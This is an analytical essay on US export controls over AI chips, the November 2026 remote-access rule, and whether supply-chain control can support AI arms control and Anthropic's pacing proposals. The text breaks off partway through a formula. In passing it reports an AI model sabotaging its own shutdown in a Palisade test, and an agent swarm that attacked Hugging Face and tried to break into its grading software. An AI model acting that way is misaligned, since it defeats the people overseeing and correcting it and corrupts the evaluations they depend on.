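# US Control of the AI Supply Chain as a Complement to International AI Arms Control

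## The AI supply chain, US export rules and the meaning of arms control

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised processors, often tens of thousands at once. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands design these processors, build the machines that make them and assemble the finished product. Since October 2022 the US government has used export law to control who may buy the processors and the machines, with China as the main target. Over the same period, officials, researchers and some AI companies have debated whether states should agree on limits to AI itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did for nuclear weapons.

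Supply-chain control is a state's power to grant, condition or refuse access to the chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power that AI requires. AI arms control consists of agreed limits between states on the development, possession or military use of AI. A state can exercise supply-chain control alone, but arms control needs at least one other party, and any agreement that mattered would need to include China. Whether supply-chain control can help bring about arms control, or partly substitute for it in the meantime, depends on who holds power over the supply and how the US government can legally use that power.

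### From design software to the data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. A background memo by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) describes a modern chip as dozens of layers of circuitry holding billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches. Nobody can lay out that many by hand, so designers such as Nvidia and AMD, both American, use electronic design automation software. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned with roots in Oregon. This makes the software a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that a buyer cannot proceed if they refuse to sell. The US government used this chokepoint in May 2025, when it told the three companies that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce.

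The design then goes to a factory. The hardest machine to replace there is the lithography scanner, which projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Scanners for the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. The Dutch government has never licensed the sale of one to China. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the chip's layers, and most of them come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

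Fabrication is even more concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI processors, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but neither could quickly take over TSMC's orders.

Without fast memory, a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor on a common base. TSMC does most of this packaging in its own plants, and specialist firms known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) do the rest.

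Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into racks, which go into data centres. This last step is much less concentrated than the earlier ones. American cloud companies are the largest operators, but anyone with money, land and electricity can build a data centre, and firms have done so from Malaysia to the Gulf. Customers anywhere can then use the chips over a network. A government that wants to control computing power at this step has to monitor a great many data centre operators and their customers, rather than the handful of factories further up the chain.

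American firms are strong in chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but the tightest chokepoints are extreme-ultraviolet lithography, in the Netherlands, and leading-edge fabrication, in Taiwan. A version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) credits the advantage in advanced chips, equipment and software to the United States "and its allies". The federal audit office, GAO, also described the country in 2026 as reliant on others for semiconductor technologies. The United States has responded by writing laws that apply to foreign factories.

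### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Commerce Control List sorts goods, software and technical knowledge into numbered entries. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, 4A090 the computers that contain them, and 3B001 much of the equipment for making them. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, and D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's entry and the country's group.

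A licence is permission for a particular transaction. BIS reviews each application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgment. This policy often matters more than the licence requirement, because the same requirement can be a ban in practice for one country and only paperwork for another. BIS can also change the policy for a product without changing the list of controlled items. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced one such change in January 2026, which put exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China under case-by-case review.

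US export rules also apply to controlled chips after they leave the United States. A company that ships a controlled chip from Singapore to Indonesia makes a "reexport", and one that hands it to a new user inside Indonesia makes an "in-country transfer". Either can require a US licence. An ordinary sale can also require one if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden end use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the use is occurring or will occur.

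Unlike the control list, which names goods, the Entity List names firms. Selling a listed firm anything under US jurisdiction generally requires a licence, even for goods that others may buy freely. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that BIS added 140 names on 2 December 2024, most of them Chinese, with some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean companies. A listed firm can try to avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to cover such affiliates, then suspended it during trade talks with China. PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a page from an automated tracker of US regulations, gives 10 January 2027 as the current end of the suspension.

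The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach of the US export controls. It treats an item made abroad as subject to US law if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American, even if the item contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that in December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-made chip, and told exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one. In principle this covers almost every chipmaking machine in the world, but BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and a list of other countries, hoping their governments would impose their own controls.

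Since nearly every advanced factory uses American tools, the rule lets Washington claim jurisdiction over chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. But BIS cannot inspect a foreign plant at will, and the rule works because companies like TSMC cannot do without American equipment, software and customers.

### From the first chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips for the Chinese market with slower links but about the same processing power as the originals.

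A year later BIS closed that gap. Its new rules, including *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the main changes. BIS replaced link speed with "performance density", which relates a chip's performance to its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might travel on to China, and widened the list of equipment. BIS also began to require licences for chips going anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China, a phrase that became important later.

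The December 2024 rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory, and one of them, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), widened US claims of jurisdiction over foreign equipment. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries, which fabricate chips designed by other firms, to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

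That same month, in its last days, the Biden administration published the most ambitious rule of the series, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Earlier rules had targeted China and likely transit points, but this one required a licence for advanced chips everywhere. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies and partners could buy without authorisation, many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive destinations could expect refusal. Small buyers had a yearly allowance. American and allied cloud companies could win a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries. BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. These are the numbers that make up a trained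 model.

The rule was designed to shape where AI capacity would grow, and it went further in this than anything before or since. It was unpopular with industry and with the governments it ranked below the top tier. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and for eighteen months it issued no comprehensive replacement.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips in that period, but it appeared that they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, partly because of demand from data centres that sold computing time to China. BIS had encouraged this trade by advising companies that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

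### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network without importing them. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the last day for public comment, after which BIS may revise the rule.

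The central provision adds a licence requirement for chips bound for any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A company counts as Chinese if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. BIS adds up the capacity at one data centre, or across linked data centres that share work as a single pool. It reviews applications case by case. The requirement also applies to chips already installed, so an operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago.

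Sellers have to collect evidence of how a data centre screens its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot supply this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the red flag. The control also covers a customer in another country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese customer, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

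Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The only exemption is for systems that just rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social networks do. The rule also has a large gap, because a chip in an American data centre has never left the country. By its terms, the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting one in Virginia.

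The second part concerns smuggling and resale. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it regards as likely points of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports every month what it shipped, to whom and in what quantity. BIS can add countries to the list. It has also said it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status, which gives countries a reason to police their data centres.

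Lawyers have described the treatment of the Gulf in different but compatible ways. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a newly licensed destination, with an exception for approved parties. A&O Shearman reports that the licence requirement applies there only as far as a separate rule of July 2026 already required a licence. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS moved the Emirates into the favoured group A:5 in July and named particular parties there that may receive certain advanced computing items without a licence. The November rule ended the worldwide licence requirement, so the Emirates would probably have dropped out of licensing altogether if the rule had not named them. Naming them keeps the requirement for everyone who is not on the July list. Exports to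 Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which BIS has long placed in group D:4, also need licences. The licensing policy for both D:4 and the Emirates is a presumption of approval.

A third set of changes concerns Chinese chip designs that foreign factories might make. Foundries and packaging firms had several ways to rebut the January 2025 presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS has removed two of them where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five newly licensed countries. In those cases BIS must generally have approved or authorised the designer. The change also affects designers outside China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless they already hold approval.

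Finally, the rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, small-buyer allowance and control on model weights. BIS no longer tries to ration AI hardware country by country, but it kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so its claim over foreign-made AI hardware is as broad as before.

It is unclear how much of this would survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison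 Foerster calls such assertions about past deployments contestable, which seems fair given the agency's earlier advice. The 2023 clause did reach further than some exporters assumed. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 that applied it to firms headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries, wherever they operate. Applying it to companies that rent time on chips, rather than buy them, stretches the clause further.

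### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure on which BIS sets its chip thresholds. It multiplies how many operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula in the legal text doubles the number of "multiply-accumulate" steps, since each is one multiplication and one addition. Including the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable, because a chip typically runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

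Nvidia rates its H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. At 16 bits, the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP. Both chips are well above 4,800 TPP, which is enough to put a chip under the strictest control. Nvidia's sales material often gives speeds twice as high because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, which BIS does not count.

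Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 crosses the line. Dividing by 36,000 gives 333.3, so the 334th B200 does, in line with press reports of about 330 top Nvidia chips. The *New Toaster* article in the National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
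| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Five racks fill a corner of a modern data centre. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s, so WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low. But the old threshold limited shipments to one buyer in a year, whereas the new one limits the computing power available at any moment to all of a data centre's covered customers combined.

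By a rough estimate, the threshold allows serious work on mid-sized models but rules out the largest training runs. Capacity of 12 million TPP equals 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. A cluster of that size running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, a plausible figure for training, would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and reach 10²⁵ in a little over six months. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

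As lawyers report the wording, a Chinese company could also avoid the new control by renting just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, provided it was not the main user of any of them. Capacity scattered this way is awkward for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it works well for running a finished model for customers.

### What an agreement on AI would limit

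Arms control treaties differ in what they restrict, and for AI the choice decides how much help control over chips can give.

An agreement could limit computing power by capping the number of chips that a country or company holds, or the number of operations used to train one model. The nearest parallel is the Cold War nuclear treaties that counted missiles and launchers, and aggregate TPP would be a ready-made unit for the limit. Supply-chain control is directly relevant to such a cap, because AI chips are physical goods made in a few known factories, and their makers know roughly how many they have sold. However, programmers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed number of chips allows more capable models each year.

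An agreement could instead forbid or delay certain kinds of development, such as training above a certain scale or building systems that improve their own successors without human direction. Proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, fall into this category. Chips help less with this kind of agreement because a data centre training a permitted model looks much like one training a forbidden model from outside, even if it is known to hold 10,000 processors. Someone would have to learn what the processors run, or the parties would have to fall back on computing power as a proxy for capability.

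Governments have made the most progress in talks about military uses. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and states have argued for over a decade about weapons that select targets by themselves. Supply-chain control has the least to offer here. A drone can recognise a target with a chip far below any export threshold. A promise about nuclear command concerns a government's internal procedures, which chip sales records cannot confirm.

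### What "complement" can mean

People who call supply-chain control a complement to arms control have at least three different things in mind.

Some argue that US export controls buy time. If China has less computing power, American developers can keep a lead and could use part of it for safety work or negotiation. This approach needs no one's consent, but it works only as long as the restrictions last, and it weakens as China builds its own chips.

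Others mean that the controls give Washington leverage. It could offer to relax them in return for limits on AI, or threaten to tighten them if talks fail. The controls are then valuable because Washington can lift them. This works only if the American negotiator can deliver chips and the Chinese negotiator wants them. Washington would lose this leverage if it had promised Congress never to sell the chips, or if it sold them whether or not China agreed to limits.

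Still others mean verification, which is checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. Suppliers know where their chips went, and they can make reporting or inspection a condition of sale. This works only while sales continue, because a country cut off from American hardware will build its data centres with its own, and American suppliers will have no records of them.

The three uses compete for the same chips. A chip withheld to preserve a lead cannot also be offered as a concession to secure a treaty, or sold and then tracked by the seller. The November 2026 rule shows this tension. It is meant to deny access to chips, which fits the aim of buying time, but its case-by-case licensing lets BIS grant access later as part of a bargain. It also requires exporters to collect information that an inspector would want, namely the number and type of chips in each data centre and who rents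 them. For now, that information goes only to Washington and covers only data centres abroad. China would be unlikely to accept it as verification of a mutual limit unless it received comparable information about data centres in the United States.

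## The case for tight controls: holding a lead and using it to slow down

Two different arguments support keeping advanced chips away from China. Some supporters of tight controls think China would sign an agreement to limit AI and then cheat, so Washington can rely only on export controls. Others think AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. They want American companies to slow down, and they favour export controls because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Both camps can support the same bills for years, but they would disagree once the United States had a comfortable lead. Those who distrust treaties want to extend the lead as fast as possible, while those who worry about safety want to use some of it to slow down.

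### Denial in place of a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose a treaty because they distrust China. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think Beijing favours AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. American law would bind American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. Second, China is behind, both in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from any agreement that slows everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

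They would instead deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea every input that the United States and its allies control: chips, cloud access, chip designs, software, skilled people and even the chips already sold abroad. Washington would act on its own authority and press allies to follow. They cite estimates that the chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years, and believe that good policy could extend it to ten.

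Much of this depends on their claim that verification is "almost impossible". An inspector can count missiles. But one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing email at noon, and nothing in the data centre's inventory changes in between. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity. (In a footnote they disclose that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this passage, working from one author's conversation with it.)

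The claim is persuasive for agreements about what models do. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, policy commentator Aditya Sinha compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but it did not cover underground tests, which they could not detect that way. A limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors would be as hard to check from outside as a ban on underground tests would have been then.

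The claim is much weaker for a cap on computing power. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of the chokepoints, and their own policy relies on that visibility. If American officials can trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can also estimate how many China has obtained. The article's examples of poor enforcement include a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks count against denying China chips as well as against a treaty, though Dodge and Hochberg take them as evidence that no treaty could work.

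There is still a good reason to trust export controls more than a treaty. If export controls miss a fifth of the chips China wants, they still block the other four-fifths, and the United States gives up only the sales. If a treaty misses a fifth of China's chips, the United States may be worse off than with no treaty, because it has restrained its own developers in exchange for a promise China is not keeping.

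The damage from cheating depends on the gap between the parties, which Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss. If a secret programme gained China one month of progress a year, the United States would have years to discover it if it started six months ahead, but would fall behind at once if the two countries were level. A lead therefore makes an imperfectly verified treaty safer to sign, and someone who accepts everything Dodge and Hochberg write about Chinese intentions could still favour controls now and a treaty later. But Dodge and Hochberg also estimate that the chokepoints will decay, which would leave Washington with neither denial nor an agreement.

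Their plan to keep chips from China also does nothing about an American system that its own developers cannot control. They describe a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it. They regard this as a reason to control the spread of such systems, yet they want the United States to go "as quickly as possible".

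### Amodei's argument: a lead as room to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of using controls to make it possible to slow down. He supported chip controls well before he supported slowing down. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he said that his support for controls and his years of warnings about an AI race "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the United States and China being equally matched. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. A month later at Davos, Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of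 Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He also said that American companies could not slow down, because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

By September Amodei had decided that a slowdown was necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had seen little use in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of work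 on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

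*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down on their own only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow down by more, China moves ahead. Amodei expects that Chinese developers would then take the risks American companies were trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, give Beijing the means to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*), so that democracies have "breathing room".

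Amodei therefore wants the US government to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. In an earlier letter, from July 2026, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei wrote that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation partly defeats a chip ban, he explained, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He wrote that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them.

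In a policy paper, Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. Democracies have a commanding lead in one, and China is close behind in the other. Anthropic says the United States could drift into the second by loosening limits on Chinese firms' "access to compute", which could include rented chips. BIS issued its remote-access rule in November, between Amodei's two essays. In the September essay, he predicted that his measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years if the government carried them out well. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), an article from Russian state media, quotes that passage and Chinese reactions to it.

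In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moves from principles to legislation. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that the essay also endorses three export-control measures: the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip sales; and the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of checking where exported chips are. Amodei responds to the objection that China will not slow down by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

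The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the November essay, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help develop later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Researchers would use the time to study the model. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

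Amodei takes international agreement seriously but does not expect much of it soon. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement in the September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement, modelled on the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Amodei calls the full pause unlikely. In November he again called for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the White House had set up with Beijing.

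This largely gives up the controls' use as leverage, so American negotiators would have to offer something else, such as shared data on incidents or American restraint. Rivals can agree on limits that protect both of them even if one keeps an advantage, so it is not strictly contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it, although Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, says it is. But at the higher levels of Amodei's ladder, China would have to accept a speed limit while the United States was working to keep it behind. Beijing seems unlikely to agree to that unless it comes to fear uncontrolled AI more than second place.

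### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to restrict. NDTV notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot offer models close to the American frontier, often at a fraction of the cost, and threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Banning chip sales and ending distillation would hurt those competitors whether or not it improved safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He sees that as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

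The pacing proposals would work at least partly against the leading companies. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial." Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But a law could also protect the leading companies if only firms with large legal departments could comply with it, a complaint that Freedom Bunker quotes from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. These points don't settle whether Amodei is right about China, but they are a reason to check his estimate that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months against other people's estimates.

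### How far behind Chinese models are

In December 2026 ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed its own. It estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American advances.

The shorter lag estimate comes mainly from Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It compares the release dates of American and Chinese models of similar ability and finds an average gap of about seven months. Release dates probably understate the gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article suggests adding two months for this, making the lag about nine. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests.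 It also quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

To estimate the longer lag, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which starts from computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even when the count includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how model ability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this alone should give a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation wins back about six and a half of them. The remainder fits the observed gap:

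13 months − 6.5 months = 6.5 months

Adding the same 6.5 months to Epoch's seven gives 13.5, so the two methods agree. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the distillation figure rests on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the figure is higher, and prefers the term "drafting", as when a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. A developer that is a few months behind can distil, but it can also use techniques that others have proven, buy older training data at a discount, and pick up ideas from publications or spies.

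The IFP estimate also suggests roughly how much of the lead depends on a given amount of computing power. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each accounts for 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. American developers would then lose a little over three months of their lead by giving up half their computing power. China would gain the same amount by doubling its own, which is why people who want to slow down care so much about chip sales. How long the present ratio will last is disputed.

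These numbers measure when models reach similar scores, not who puts AI to better use. Stefan Bauschard, an educator who writes about AI, objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. China might have the weaker model but more factories, robots and engineers using it. If so, a six-month lead on tests might be worth little militarily, and losing it might matter less than Amodei fears.

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. In one, the government restricts what goes into AI development, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. In the other, companies keep developing at full speed but hold finished models back for longer before release. This would probably preserve the real gap or even widen it, since Chinese developers would have to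 wait for the models they learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly suggests starting with domestic regulation, then trying to extend it abroad.

Companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows a cut of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. ChinaTalk is cautious about both claims, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and because customers can see a coding model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences work, the lead should grow towards 13 months, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China much, because Chinese progress would depend less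 on American progress.

### A waiting period set against a six-month lead

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days can be tested against these estimates. A pessimistic assumption is that the wait delays American progress by its full length. If the United States starts with a six-month lead and China keeps its usual pace, the United States would still be four months ahead after a 60-day wait and three months ahead after a 90-day wait.

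Now suppose that China has less to copy while American developers wait, and that this halves its pace. (IFP's estimate that distillation recovers half the lead makes halving plausible, but it doesn't directly measure pace.) A 60-day wait then shortens the American lead by one month, to five months, and a 90-day wait shortens it by one and a half, to four and a half. In practice the slowdown would come late, because a developer six months behind still has six months of existing American models to learn from.

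The US could therefore wait once without losing its lead under either assumption. Repeated waits are the problem, since the rule would apply to every new generation of models. The table gives the remaining lead in months, with a minus sign where China has moved ahead. The last two rows assume that distillation and other copying have stopped, so the lead starts at 13 months and China's pace does not depend on America's.

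| Assumption | Wait | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's pace unchanged | 60 days | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| China's pace unchanged | 90 days | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| China's pace halved during the wait | 60 days | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| China's pace halved during the wait | 90 days | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| No copying | 60 days | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
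| No copying | 90 days | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If a new generation arrives every six months, four generations take two years, and the three to five years ahead that Amodei regards as decisive would span six to ten. A six-month lead would not last that long. Even with China's pace halved and the shorter wait, it would run out at the sixth generation. To hold the lead steady, something has to add one to three months per generation, and Amodei expects tighter export controls to do this. His argument therefore depends on controls that continually widen the gap, rather than merely maintain today's.

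The table is too pessimistic in one respect, however. The waiting period does not stop research. It stops a company from using its newest model for research, and the staff carry on with the previous one. Let W be the length of the wait and s the speed of research with the new model compared with the old one. Work that takes W with the old model would take W/s with the new one, so the real setback is

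W × (1 − 1/s)

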